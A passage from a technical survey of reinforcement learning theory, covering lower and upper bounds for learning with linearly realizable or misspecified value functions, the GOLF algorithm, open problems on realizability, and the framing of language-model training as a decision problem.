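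The rule for choosing among the remaining candidates also matters. Suppose there is one state with two actions, and two candidates remain. One assigns the actions values of 1 and 0, and the other assigns 0.49 and 0.51. A common form of pessimism selects the candidate whose best value is lowest, which is the second, and so takes the second action. If the first candidate is true, this loses 1. Choosing the action with the best worst case means taking the first action, which loses at most 0.02. The paper's algorithm generalizes this more robust rule to full MDPs. It chooses a random mixture of policies that limits the loss under every remaining model, and gives less weight to models whose optimal policies the data cover poorly.

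Even the robust rule needs a further condition to get around the lower bound. One such condition is a gap, meaning that in every state the best action is better than all others by at least Δ. Chen and Jiang used a gap together with density ratios in 2022, but their method required either the size of the gap as an input or some additional data collected online. The robust rule adapts to the gap of the true Q* without needing its size as an input, though its guarantee necessarily weakens as Δ shrinks. For continuous actions, where neighbouring actions have nearly equal values and no gap exists, a curvature condition on the set of available features can replace the gap condition.

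A third condition changes the objective by adding a penalty for departing from a reference policy. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy varies smoothly with Q*, so a difference of Δ no longer switches it from one action to another. The loss is quadratic in the remaining difference between the policies, and the sample complexity is of order 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ in earlier work. The penalty also makes partial coverage a stronger assumption. The optimal penalized policy gives positive probability to every action the reference policy takes, so the data must include all of those actions in the states the optimal penalized policy visits. If the reference policy sometimes takes x and y in the three-step problem, a dataset that contains only z at the last step no longer satisfies partial coverage.

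## Interactive learning when only the optimal values are representable

The offline examples in the previous section are hard because the data omit something the learner needs to know. A learner that can act could collect the missing information itself. In the problem of Foster and colleagues, it would try both first actions a few times and compare the returns. So a learner that collects its own data might not need completeness.

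In the simplest case, the class is linear and Q*(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ*⟩ for d known features and an unknown vector θ*. Although θ* has only d entries, finding a good policy from rewards and next states can still take exponentially many observations.

### Hiding the best action from a planner

*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proves an exponential lower bound even for a planner with a full simulator. The paper's problem has a huge set of actions, each with its own unit vector. Any two of these vectors are nearly orthogonal, with an inner product between −¼ and ¼. A high-dimensional space can contain very many such vectors, about 3 billion with 2,800 features.

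One secret action a* is the best choice in every state where the choice matters. The rules are as follows:

- Taking a* pays a reward and ends the episode. The reward is about 0.75 at the first step and shrinks roughly geometrically at later ones.
- Repeating an earlier action ends the episode with no reward.
- Any other action pays nothing and leads to a new state, so the states form a tree.
- At the last step, any action that is neither a* nor a repeat pays 1 with probability at most ρ = 1/(3 · 1.5^H), and otherwise 0.

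The unknown parameter vector is ρ · (1, v), where v is the vector of a*. The features are scaled so that Q* is exactly linear, and they do not depend on which action is a*. At the first step, every other action has a Q* value between about 0.33 and 0.50, because it leaves the option of taking a* at the next step. A wrong first choice therefore lowers the achievable value by at least 0.25.

Until the planner queries a* or receives one of the rare rewards at the last step, it sees only zero rewards and transitions that do not depend on which action is a*. For H = 50, ρ is about one in two billion. The proof implies that a planner guaranteed to lose at most 0.07 needs about 150 million queries on average in some problem of this family with 2,800 features. In general, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the smaller of d and H. Least-squares value iteration solves every problem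 with linear Q*, but the bound Weisz and colleagues prove for it is of order H⁵d^{H+1}/ε² queries, which is useful only for very short horizons.

The transitions in this construction are deterministic, so the difficulty comes from the random rewards at the last step. If the rewards were deterministic too, each one would give the planner a linear equation for θ*. Wen and Van Roy showed in 2013 that, when both transitions and rewards are deterministic, a learner needs to act suboptimally at most d times, however many episodes it plays, because each time it does, it rules out at least one dimension of the space of possible parameters.

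### How many actions the lower bound needs

Billions of actions may seem to be the real source of the trouble. Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, show that far fewer suffice. With about min(d^{1/4}, √H) actions, a planner with a full simulator can still need

2^{Ω(min(d^{1/4}, √H))}

queries. For d = 10,000 and H = 100, that is about 10 actions if the constants are 1. The bound itself is then only 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, so it says little about problems of this size, but it grows faster than any polynomial in d and H.

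For a fixed number of actions A, the same paper gives an upper bound polynomial in (dH/ε)^A. The bound holds when the optimal state value V*(s) = max_a Q*(s, a) is linear in known features, or when Q* is linear and transitions are deterministic. The planner needs only resets to states it has already seen. The paper left open the case of linear Q* with random transitions and a fixed number of actions.

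Splitting each decision into a series of binary choices, so that 1,024 actions become 10 steps, does not in general remove the dependence on A. The intermediate steps are new states that need features representing their optimal values, and the lower bound implies that no general method can construct a small set of such features from the old ones.

The number of samples needed can depend on states that no policy can reach. If both V* and Q* are linear at *every* state, and the learner knows all the features in advance, an algorithm by Du and colleagues (2021) needs only polynomially many samples for any number of actions. If they are linear only at the reachable states, the exponential lower bound applies. When linearity holds everywhere, the learner can discard, before collecting data, every parameter vector for which the largest Q-value at some state differs from the state value. When it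 holds only at the reachable states, a mismatch at an unreachable state does not rule out a parameter vector, and the learner does not know which states are reachable. Weisz and colleagues point out that in robotics the reachable set often has a complicated shape, so features that are correct everywhere would have to encode a lot of information about it.

### A constant gap between actions

In the tree problem, a* is barely better than the other actions at the last step, so it is reasonable to require a constant gap between the best and second-best action in every state.

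With a full simulator, linear Q* is learnable when there is a gap. The learner first estimates Q* at the last step to within less than half the gap, so the greedy action is optimal in every state. It then samples state-action pairs at the step before and follows these optimal actions to the end. The expected return from each pair is exactly its Q* value, so regression needs only realizability. Repeating this back to the first step gives an optimal policy, and errors do not build up because each step's returns come from following optimal actions.

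Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, prove that this fails for an online learner. Their problem again has a secret best action a* and exponentially many actions with nearly orthogonal vectors, this time with inner products between −1/6 and 1/6. Apart from one terminal state, there is one state for each action, and an episode starts in a random one of these. Taking action j in state i leads to state j with some probability p between 1/6 and 1/2, and otherwise to the terminal state. The action a* instead pays between 1/6 and 1/2 and ends the episode. (A state's own action also ends it, for a reward of 1/8.)

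The other actions carry a small penalty that makes Q* linear. Suppose p = 1/3 for some action j, and the inner product of its vector with that of a* is 0.1. State j is then worth 0.1 + 1/3 ≈ 0.433, since the learner can take a* there. The penalty for moving is p/3 ≈ 0.111, so the Q* value of action j is

−0.111 + 0.433/3 ≈ 0.033 = p · 0.1

In general, Q* is p times the inner product of the two vectors. The learner knows p and the vector of j in advance, so Q* is linear in the unknown vector of a*. The best action is always worth at least 1/24 more than any other.

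An online learner can learn about a* only by taking it by accident or by being in a nonterminal state at the last step, where the rewards depend on a*. Each move leaves the learner in a nonterminal state with probability at most ½, so with H = 40 its chance of being in one at the last step is below one in 500 billion. Wang and colleagues conclude that a learner needs a number of samples exponential in the smaller of d and H to come within 0.05 of the optimum, even if it only has to succeed with probability just over 10%.

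Resets would make the problem easy. Unlike an online learner, a learner with resets can return to an earlier state after an unlucky transition and repeat its last move until it survives, which takes at most six attempts on average. After about 6H attempts it reaches the last step, where the rewards of d suitable actions determine the vector of a*.

Online learning with a gap becomes feasible again under certain conditions on the environment. One is hypercontractivity, which limits the tails of the feature distribution. It requires that, under every policy, the fourth moment of any linear function of the features be at most a constant times the square of its second moment. In the hard problem, some policy violates this by an exponential factor because the features are nonzero only in the rare episodes that survive.

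### When every policy has linear values

Learning becomes easier under the all-policy assumption from the first section, that the Q-function of *every* policy is linear in the features. Earlier algorithms for this setting relied on resets. *Online RL in Linearly $q^\pi$-Realizable MDPs* (Weisz, György and Szepesvári, 2023) gives the first algorithm that learns from ordinary episodes with polynomial sample complexity, regardless of the number of actions.

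Completeness can fail even when the values of all policies are representable. Suppose that at the start state, action 1 gives reward 1 and ends the episode, while action 2 gives reward 0 and leads to a second state, where both actions give reward 1 and end the episode. A single feature equal to 1 everywhere represents the values of all policies, since they are all 1. But if a candidate value function assigns θ to the second state, its backup at the start state is 1 for action 1 and θ for action 2, which the feature can represent only if θ is 1.

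In this example the failure occurs at a state where the choice of action makes no difference. Weisz and colleagues show that such states are the only obstacle. They define the range of a state as the largest difference in value between two of its actions, over all policies. If every state has a range of at least α, the problem is a linear MDP, with parameters whose length grows as 1/α.

A simplified version of the argument shows how linearity for many policies constrains the dynamics. Suppose that, for some way of continuing afterwards, the best and worst actions at every next state s′ differ in value by at least α. Let f be any function of s′ with values between 0 and 1. One policy always takes the worst action at s′. Another mixes in the best action just often enough to raise the value of s′ by α · f(s′). Both policies have linear Q-functions one step earlier, and the difference between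 them is

α · E[ f(s′) ] given s and a

So the average of f over next states is linear in φ(s, a) for every such f, which defines a linear MDP. Rewards must also be linear, because they are the Q-function minus the average value of the next state. If only Q* is linear, there is no second Q-function to subtract, and the dynamics remain unconstrained.

If the learner knew which states have a small range, it could take a fixed action in them, treat the skipped steps as part of one long transition, and learn the linear MDP that remains. Since it doesn't, the algorithm of Weisz and colleagues guesses which states to skip and runs a version of ELEANOR, the exploration algorithm that Zanette and colleagues analysed under low inherent Bellman error. If the data contradict the guess, it shrinks an ellipsoid that contains the parameters of all policies, which improves its estimates of the ranges. About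 d such corrections per step are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

The algorithm is computationally inefficient. A later algorithm by Mhammedi (2024) also uses polynomially many episodes and reduces the computation to polynomially many calls to a solver for cost-sensitive classification, where different mistakes have different penalties.

The results for linear classes depend on what exactly is linear, and on access and the number of actions:

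| What is linear | Further condition | Access | Number of actions | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q* | none | full simulator | about min(d^{1/4}, √H) or more | exponential |
| Q* | deterministic transitions | resets | fixed | polynomial |
| Q* | deterministic transitions and rewards | online episodes | any | polynomial |
| Q* | constant gap | full simulator | any | polynomial |
| Q* | constant gap | online episodes | exponentially many | exponential |
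| Q* and V* at all states | features known in advance | online episodes | any | polynomial |
| Q^π for every policy | none | online episodes | any | polynomial |

### General classes and the GOLF algorithm

Neural networks and other general classes have no fixed features that could limit how much there is to explore. Coverability does this job instead, since it bounds how differently the policies under consideration can distribute their visits. The standard algorithm is GOLF, which Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi introduced in 2021. Before each episode it does the following:

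1. It keeps every candidate in F whose estimated squared Bellman errors on the data so far add up to at most a threshold β. The estimate includes the minimax correction described earlier, with F as its own helper class.
2. Among the remaining candidates, it chooses the one that assigns the highest value to the start.
3. It runs that candidate's greedy policy for one episode and adds the result to the data.

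The second step makes the learner explore. A candidate that promises a high value either delivers it or produces data that count against it.

Xie and colleagues derive the regret bound quoted in the first section from this observation. Under completeness, Q* stays among the candidates with high probability, so the chosen candidate predicts at least the optimal value. The loss in an episode is then at most the predicted value minus the true value of the policy, which equals the sum of the candidate's average Bellman errors along the episode. Consider one step of the horizon. Let eₜ be the size of the Bellman error of the candidate in episode t, dₜ the distribution of its policy's visits, and Dₜ the sum of the earlier distributions d₁ + … + dₜ₋₁. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

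Σ dₜ · eₜ ≤ √( Σ dₜ²/Dₜ ) · √( Σ Dₜ · eₜ² )

where the sums run over episodes and over pairs of states and actions. Each candidate has passed the test on earlier data, so the second factor is of order √(Tβ) after T episodes. For the first factor, coverability provides a distribution μ with dₜ ≤ C · μ in every episode. Once a pair has enough earlier visits, the sum of dₜ/Dₜ over episodes is only of order log T, so the whole factor is of order √(C · log T). (The proof counts the first few visits to each pair separately.) With β of order log(TH|F|/δ), adding up the H steps gives the stated bound.

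Without completeness, the test's correction can hide a candidate's error. The learner may then keep choosing an overoptimistic candidate, even though its policy repeatedly earns less reward than predicted.

Newer algorithms explore differently but still assume Bellman completeness. *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2025) replaces optimism with exploration aimed at gaining information. For complete classes with bounded coverability, the algorithm's regret grows as √T, compared with T^{2/3} for earlier methods of this kind. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* can replace completeness with realizability, but only when transitions are deterministic and the learner observes a single reward for the whole episode.

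### Two substitutes for completeness

If the learner can reset to states it has already visited, realizability and coverability are enough for sample-efficient learning. *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, an essay by Li, credits this result to Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024), who use a variant of GOLF. The variant draws the next state repeatedly instead of using GOLF's correction.

This is consistent with the lower bound for linear Q*, which holds even with a full simulator, because coverability is very large in the tree problem. For each action, there is a candidate Q-function whose greedy policy takes that action first. With 3 billion actions, any distribution gives some action a probability of at most one in 3 billion, so coverability is at least 3 billion. The bound of Mhammedi and colleagues on the number of samples is therefore also very large.

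The other known substitute is a second function class. Amortila, Foster and colleagues (2024) assume, in addition to coverability and a realizable value class, a class that contains the ratio of visit probabilities d^π/d^π′ for every pair of policies. The learner can use these ratios to reweight its past data to match the visits of a new policy, and then test a candidate by its average Bellman error, as in the offline case. The data come from a mixture of many policies, but pairwise ratios are enough because the ratio of the new policy to the mixture is 1 divided by the average of d^π′/d^π over the policies π′ in the mixture.

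Offline methods that use density ratios require data that already cover the target policy. An exploring learner starts without such data, so some ratios are extremely large or infinite. The algorithm truncates these ratios and relies on optimism to reach regions where data are missing. Its guarantee still depends on the size of the ratio class.

### Whether realizability is enough online

Neither substitute settles whether a value class alone is enough for learning in ordinary episodes. According to *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, which cites papers from 2025, it is still unknown whether an online learner can always find a near-optimal policy when the class F contains Q*, using a number of samples polynomial in coverability, log|F|, the number of actions, H and 1/ε. Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture that it cannot.

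The lower bounds already described do not resolve the open problem. The constructions with exponentially many actions do not apply because the problem allows the number of samples to grow with the number of actions. The basic offline counterexample of Foster and colleagues does not apply to online learning either, because an online learner visits only the planted states, where all backups are constant and lie in the class.

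Li explains why a new construction is hard to find. A learner with a realizable *model* class 𝓜 needs only a number of samples polynomial in coverability and log|𝓜|. A hard family must therefore contain vastly more MDPs than value functions. It also needs about 2^H different optimal policies, since the learner could otherwise try each of them in turn. The sizes have to be roughly

|𝓜| ≈ 2^(2^H), |F| = |Π| ≈ 2^H

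For H = 20, there are about a million value functions and 2 to the power of a million MDPs, so a typical value function must be optimal in a huge number of MDPs.

The best-known hard problems are combination locks, in which only one action at each step keeps the learner on the path to a reward at the end. In the version with rich observations, each hidden state can produce many different images, and the learner does not know which images belong to the same state. Each way of grouping the images gives a different Q*, so there are about as many value functions as MDPs, while the number of policies is small. These constructions show that a policy class is not enough, but they do not settle whether a value class of moderate size is.

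A hard family would also have to become easy once the learner can use resets. Few known constructions are hard without resets and easy with them. Wang, Wang and Kakade's problem is one, but its proof is specific to linear Q*. Li mentions another from work on policy classes, again with the proportions of the combination lock. If the conjecture is false, the learner would probably need a new kind of algorithm, since most existing ones minimize some form of Bellman error and run into the double-sampling problem.

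### Learning with only a policy class

The weakest form of realizability, which assumes only that the policy class Π contains an optimal policy, is not enough for online learning, even when coverability is small. In his thesis, Li proves a related result for the agnostic setting, where the learner competes with the best policy in Π. He constructs a problem with constant coverability in which the learner needs exponentially many samples even with a full simulator. The relevant quantity is the spanning capacity, which is roughly the largest coverability that the policy class could have in any MDP.

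With resets, low coverability can therefore help a learner that has a value class, but not one that has only a policy class. This is plausibly because a candidate value function makes predictions at every step that the learner can check against data. A policy makes no such predictions, so the learner has little evidence about it until it observes the policy's return.

Researchers studying policy classes therefore often give the learner more help with exploration. In the μ-reset setting, the learner can start an episode at any step h from a given distribution μₕ, and the goal is a sample complexity polynomial in log|Π| and the concentrability of these distributions. Policy search by dynamic programming, a classical method, works backward from the last step. At each step it draws states from μₕ, tries different actions, follows the policies already chosen for later steps, and selects the member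 of Πₕ with the highest average return.

The best choice at step h depends on the policies chosen for later steps, just as the target of fitted Q-iteration depends on the current candidate. The standard guarantee therefore assumes policy completeness, which requires that for every policy π in Π and every step h, the rule that picks the action with the highest Q^π in each state belongs to Πₕ. For example, suppose going left at the first step gives a reward of 1 if the learner then follows policy g and 0 if it follows policy b, while going right always gives ½. A class with only "left" at the first step and both g and b at the second contains the optimal policy, but it is not complete because it lacks "right", the best first action when b follows.

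Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) asked whether the condition is necessary. According to *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, they prove that no algorithm can achieve the desired sample complexity in the μ-reset setting if Π is arbitrary, so that neither completeness nor realizability holds. Their construction requires that Π contain no optimal policy, and they could not easily extend it to the realizable case.

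They also show that policy search by dynamic programming and a related method, conservative policy iteration, can fail under realizability alone. The result covers only these two algorithms, and a trivial algorithm that learns the best action at the first step solves the same example. The essay leaves open whether any algorithm can succeed with μ-resets and a realizable policy class. Li suspects that none can, although there is some evidence that resets to visited states would help here too.

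## How a small approximation error grows with the number of features

Most of the lower bounds in the previous section hold even when the optimal values are exactly linear in the features. When values are only close to linear, a further difficulty appears, even in a bandit with a single state, where errors have no horizon over which to accumulate. Suppose the learner has k actions, or arms, each with a known vector of d features, and some linear function of the features predicts every arm's average reward to within ε. In the worst case, the learner must try a huge number of arms to find one whose average reward is within a small multiple of ε of the best. With few trials, it can guarantee only that its loss is of order ε√d.

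### A hidden arm among nearly orthogonal features

The hard problem takes three steps to build:

1. Choose k unit vectors in d dimensions such that the inner product of any two lies between −c and c, where c = √(8 log k/(d−1)). Random unit vectors will usually do.
2. Use these as the arms' feature vectors. Pick one arm at random, let it pay δ, and let all others pay 0.
3. Take the linear function whose parameter vector is δ times the feature vector of the paying arm. It predicts δ for that arm, which is correct, and something between −cδ and cδ for every other arm. The approximation error is therefore at most ε = cδ.

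With a million arms and d about 11,000, c is 0.1, so the hidden arm's reward δ is 10 times the approximation error ε. If that reward is 1, a linear function predicts every arm's reward to within 0.1. The learner can't use this to find the hidden arm, because the features were fixed before the arm was chosen. A trial of any other arm returns 0 and rules out only that arm, so the search takes about 500,000 trials on average, even without noise. If rewards were exactly linear, d trials of arms with linearly independent features would be enough to determine every reward. Here those trials would most likely all return 0, and a learner that assumed exact linearity would conclude that every arm's reward is 0.

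Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, turn this into a general bound. For some set of features with enough arms, a learner that always loses less than δ needs at least

½ · exp( (d−1)/8 · (ε/δ)² )

trials on average. At d = 11,000 this is about 4 × 10²³ trials for a loss below 5ε and 470,000 for a loss below 10ε. For 20ε it is only 16, so the bound has almost nothing to say about a learner that accepts that much error.

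### The matching upper bound

To see how √d arises, let d = 100 and suppose the learner tries 100 arms whose features are the standard basis vectors. The best linear function predicts a reward of 0 for each arm, but the true reward is ε. Least squares then sets all 100 parameters to ε. Another arm has 100 features all equal to 0.1, and its true reward may be 0. Least squares predicts 100 · 0.1 · ε = 10ε = √d · ε for it, because the small errors all have the same sign and add up.

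Lattimore and colleagues prove that a careful choice of arms prevents anything much worse. Their learner tries at most 4d log log d + 16 arms, chosen by a near-optimal version of the Kiefer–Wolfowitz design from the section on linear models. Let ρ(a) be the weight of arm a in the design, G the weighted average of aaᵀ, and Δₐ the amount by which the linear function misses the reward of a. The misses change the prediction for an arm b by

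Σ ρ(a) · Δₐ · bᵀG⁻¹a ≤ ε · √(bᵀG⁻¹b) ≤ ε · √(2d)

The first inequality follows from |Δₐ| ≤ ε and Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second holds because the design was chosen to satisfy it. The linear function may also differ from the reward of b by up to ε, so every prediction is within ε(1 + √(2d)) of the true reward. The arm with the highest prediction therefore has a reward at most 2ε(1 + √(2d)) below that of the best arm.

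For d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.30 after at most 627 trials, regardless of the number of arms. For d = 11,000, the multiplier on ε is about 300, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the guarantee is informative only if ε is below 1/300. The guarantee is consistent with the hidden-arm problem, where the best reward is only 10ε, so a learner that misses it still loses much less than 300ε. The upper and lower bounds differ by a constant and a factor of √(log k).

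With noisy rewards, the total shortfall over n rounds is at most of order

√(dn · log(nk)) + εn · √d · log n

The first term becomes negligible per round as n grows, but the second does not. Lattimore and colleagues also show that, in reinforcement learning with a full simulator, approximate policy iteration loses at most order ε√d/(1−γ)² if the Q-function of every policy is within ε of linear. They believe the dependence on the horizon, which contributes a factor of 400 at γ = 0.95, cannot be improved.

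These guarantees depend on the learner choosing which arms to try. In a contextual bandit the available arms change from round to round, so the learner cannot follow a fixed design. Lattimore and colleagues show that LinUCB, the standard optimistic algorithm for linear rewards, can then fail badly. In their example the true parameters are (½, −½). For a long time the only available arm has features (ε, 0) in odd rounds and (0, ε) in even rounds. A linear model would give rewards of ε/2 and −ε/2, but misspecification shifts them by ε in opposite directions, to −ε/2 and ε/2. The estimate therefore converges to (−½, ½), with both signs wrong. The learner then has to choose between an arm with features (2, 1) and reward ½, and an arm with reward 0. It predicts −½ for the first arm, so it picks the second and loses ½ in every remaining round. This happens however small ε is, although a smaller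 ε requires a longer early phase. Adding a bonus for the possible effect of misspecification restores a loss per round of order ε√(d log n), but the algorithm has to know ε.

### The exchange over good representations

Lattimore and colleagues were responding to *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, in which Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) answered no. They used a binary tree with deterministic transitions and two actions, in which a single leaf gives a reward of 1. Every state has its own nearly orthogonal feature vector. At each level, only the state on the path to the rewarding leaf can have a nonzero value, so a multiple of that state's feature vector approximates any policy's values at that level. A tree with 21 levels has about a million leaves, and finding the rewarding one is the bandit problem above in another form.

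The theorem shows that an approximation error of order √(H/d) can force a learner to sample a number of trajectories exponential in H, even if it knows all the transitions. Du, Kakade and colleagues therefore suggested that the difficulty comes from not knowing on which distribution of states the regression should be accurate, rather than from exploration in the usual sense. They also thought the result relevant to practice for two reasons. The last layer of a large neural network supplies many features, so √(H/d) can be small. Random features also work in the construction, so almost every choice of features makes the tree hard.

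Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, drew a different lesson from the random features. If features generated without any knowledge of the rewards reach an error of 0.1, then an error of 0.1 is no sign that the features are informative. The error that uninformative features can achieve falls as their number grows, so one has to judge ε together with d. For the hidden-arm construction to work, ε√d must be at least √(8 log k), which is about 10.5 for a million arms. Van Roy and Dong prove that if ε√d is at most 1/100, a learner finds an arm within ¼ of the best in at most

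3d · log(1 + 1/(dε²))

trials, whatever the number of arms. For d = 100 and ε = 0.001 this is about 2,800. Their proof comes from work on the eluder dimension, which *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also uses for general function classes. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which no value is predictable from the earlier ones, in the sense that two functions in the class can nearly agree on all earlier inputs and still differ on the next.

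The two sides' theorems are compatible. Du, Kakade and colleagues later added a note to their paper saying that the replies show that their bound has the right dependence on ε and d. The remaining disagreement was about what counts as a "good" approximation. A uniform error of 0.1 would be good in supervised learning, but with 11,000 features the general guarantees only become useful at errors far below that. I find Van Roy and Dong's reading of the example more convincing, but it is of limited help to someone with a large network, who cannot easily measure the worst-case error and so cannot tell which regime applies.

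### Problems where the factor is smaller

The factor √d is a worst case over sets of features. If the features only sort the arms into d groups, and rewards within a group are within ε of a common value, trying one arm per group is enough to predict every arm's reward to within 2ε, however large d is, because errors from different groups do not add up.

A sparse parameter vector, with only s nonzero entries, also helps. Lattimore and colleagues had been only modestly optimistic about sparsity, but Dong and Yang showed in 2023 that order (d/ε)^s samples are enough for a loss of order ε. A counting argument makes this plausible. A fine grid over all vectors with s nonzero entries has about (d/ε)^s members, and the learner can try the arm that is best under each one. One of these members is close to the true parameters, so its arm is nearly optimal. In the hidden-arm problem, the parameter vector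 typically has thousands of nonzero entries, so the grid would be far too large to search.

Du, Yang and Wang (2024), in *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation*, ask whether this carries over to a horizon of H steps when Q* is within ε of a sparse linear function. Trying every combination of candidates takes a number of trials exponential in H. Working backward from the last step also fails, because the learner needs accurate values for all actions to produce labels for the previous step, and it cannot get the error below 2ε without trying nearly every action. For example, suppose the only feature equals ε for every arm, the unknown parameter is 1 or −1, and all arms but one have reward 0. The remaining arm's reward can be 2ε or −2ε, and until the learner finds that arm, any estimate of its reward is off by at least 2ε in one of the two cases. If the error doubles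 at every step, it grows by a factor of about a million over 20 steps.

Du, Yang and Wang avoid the doubling with an algorithm that keeps a separate set of candidates for each step, runs the most optimistic ones and discards those whose predictions prove wrong. Its loss is at most 2Hε plus terms that shrink with more data, and for fixed s the number of samples is polynomial in d and H. This loss is nearly the best possible, because one can divide the horizon into blocks of T steps and place a reward of ε at the end of one path in each block. These rewards are no larger than the approximation error, so a learner cannot use the features to find them. With H = 100 and T = 20, each of the five blocks has about a million paths, and a learner that does not search them loses 5ε.

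Work from 2026 changes the objective instead. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, subtract from the reward 1/η times the KL divergence from a reference policy. This can make a hidden arm not worth finding. If one arm in a million pays 1 and the reference policy picks arms uniformly, the best achievable value of the penalized objective is

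(1/η) · log( 1 + (e^η − 1)/10⁶ )

which is less than two millionths at η = 1 and about 0.31 at η = 20. Hong and colleagues prove regret bounds for contextual bandits in which the best function in the class is uniformly close to the true reward. Their main algorithms must know how close, and their theorem for longer horizons additionally assumes that the learner's confidence bounds are valid.

### Why average error gives less protection

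The hidden-arm problem appears only slightly misspecified when misspecification is measured by average error. If the hidden arm has reward 1, the function that predicts 0 everywhere has a root mean square error of 0.001 over a million equally frequent arms. In supervised learning, a predictor is judged by its average error on the distribution that produced the data. Lattimore and colleagues point out that least squares then achieves a mean squared error of order d/n + ε², with no factor multiplying ε². A bandit learner, however, uses its predictions to choose a single arm, and a small average error does not guarantee a small error at that arm.

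A small worst-case error guarantees that one function in the class is accurate under every distribution, but least squares may choose a different one. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) constructs a class of two functions for which this happens. For example, suppose the true function is 0 everywhere. The first candidate is 0.05 everywhere, and the second is exactly right on 99% of the data and slightly below 0.5 on the remaining 1%. The first has a mean squared error of 0.0025, and the second has slightly less, since 0.01 · 0.5² = 0.0025. With unlimited data, least squares picks the second. If a new policy spends all its time in the 1% region, the second candidate's mean squared error rises to nearly 0.25, while the first's remains 0.0025.

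The error grows by a factor of C, the concentrability coefficient, which is 100 here. In general, least squares can have a mean squared error of almost Cε² under the new distribution, however much data it has. If only the average error of the class is small, no method that returns a member of the class can avoid this factor C, because the class might contain only the second function.

#### Comparing candidates only where they disagree

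When the worst-case error is small, Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy can remove the factor with a method they call disagreement-based regression. For every pair of candidates f and g, it compares their squared errors only at data points where f and g differ by at least 3ε. It then returns the f that does best against its toughest opponent:

min over f, max over g, of the average of 1{|f − g| ≥ 3ε} · [ (f − y)² − (g − y)² ]

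In the example, 3ε is 0.15, and the two candidates differ by that much only in the 1% region. The method therefore no longer counts the second candidate's small advantage on the other 99%, and it picks the first.

The same reasoning works in general. Let g be the candidate that is within ε of the truth everywhere. Wherever f differs from g by less than 3ε, f is within 4ε of the truth, so ignoring those points does little harm. Wherever f and g differ by more, f is off by at least 2ε and g by at most ε, so f loses the comparison at every such point and has no way to make up for it elsewhere. The resulting mean squared error under the new distribution is at most

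17ε² + order of C · log(|F|/δ)/n

where δ is again the allowed failure probability. The coefficient C now multiplies only a term that vanishes with more data. Because of the constant 17, the bound improves on Cε² only when C is larger than that. The method as stated also requires an upper bound on ε, though an extension chooses the threshold from the data. The more serious limitation is computation, because the comparison is neither smooth nor convex and there is no known efficient way to carry it out.

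Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy add the same filter to the minimax method for offline reinforcement learning. If realizability and completeness hold up to a worst-case error ε, the filter reduces the loss that remains with unlimited data from order ε√C/(1−γ) to order ε/(1−γ). For ε = 0.01, C = 100 and γ = 0.95, with constants of 1, this loss falls from 2 to 0.2. The maximum return is 20 if rewards are at most 1. A version of GOLF with the filter gives a similar result for online learning under coverability.

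This is consistent with the lower bound of order ε√d. In the hidden-arm problem, C is at least a million, so the statistical term becomes small only after the learner has had time to try every arm. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy note that the amplification is unavoidable when the data cover only feature directions.

### Approximation factors in policy evaluation

Some problems amplify misspecification error even when the policy does not change after training. The approximation factor measures this amplification as the error of an estimator with unlimited data divided by the error of the best function in the class. Ordinary least squares has a factor of 1 on the distribution its training data came from. *The Optimal Approximation Factors in Misspecified Off-Policy Value Function Estimation* (Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári, 2023) determines how small the factor can be when a learner uses linear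 features to estimate the value function of a fixed policy.

For the root mean square error over the data, they show that the factor of least-squares temporal-difference learning is at most

√( 1 + (γM/σ)² )

Here M is the largest factor by which one step of the transitions, followed by a regression, can increase the size of a function on the data. σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix A that the method must invert, after rescaling the features so that the average of φφᵀ is the identity. The method can therefore go wrong when the transitions lead to states that are rare in the data, or when A is nearly singular.

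The two-state problem with values θ and 2θ shows both effects. Change the rewards so that the true values are 2 and −1. The best fit is θ = 0, with a root mean square error of 1.58. At γ = 0.95 the method returns θ = −4.07, with an error of 6.63, which is 4.2 times as large. In this problem M is 1.34 and σ is |1 − 1.2γ|, so the factor changes sharply with γ:

| γ | Actual factor | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
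| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| 0.83 | 125 | 278 |
| 0.95 | 4.2 | 9.2 |

Whether another estimator can improve on this bound depends on what the learner observes. If it sees only the features, Amortila, Jiang and Szepesvári prove that in the worst case no estimator improves on the bound by more than a constant factor. The same holds if the learner sees the states but some are missing from the data. The example with states A and B from the section on offline data is an extreme case, in which the matrix is 0 and no estimator has a finite factor. When error is measured as the largest error over all states, the optimal factor with incomplete data is of order 1 + (1+γ)/σ′, where σ′ is the smallest singular value of the matrix A without the rescaling.

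A factor of 1 is possible if the data include every state and the learner can tell the states apart. The learner can then estimate each state's rewards and transitions separately, compute the true values and project them onto the class. The amount of data required grows with the number of states.

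## Language-model training as a decision problem without Bellman completeness

Text generation is a decision problem with unusually simple transitions. A language model is a policy that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Researchers describe its training as either a bandit problem or an MDP. In the bandit version, the state is a prompt x, the single action is the entire response y, and the reward r(x, y) measures the response's quality. In the MDP version, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token. The horizon H is the length of the response, and often the only reward comes at the end.

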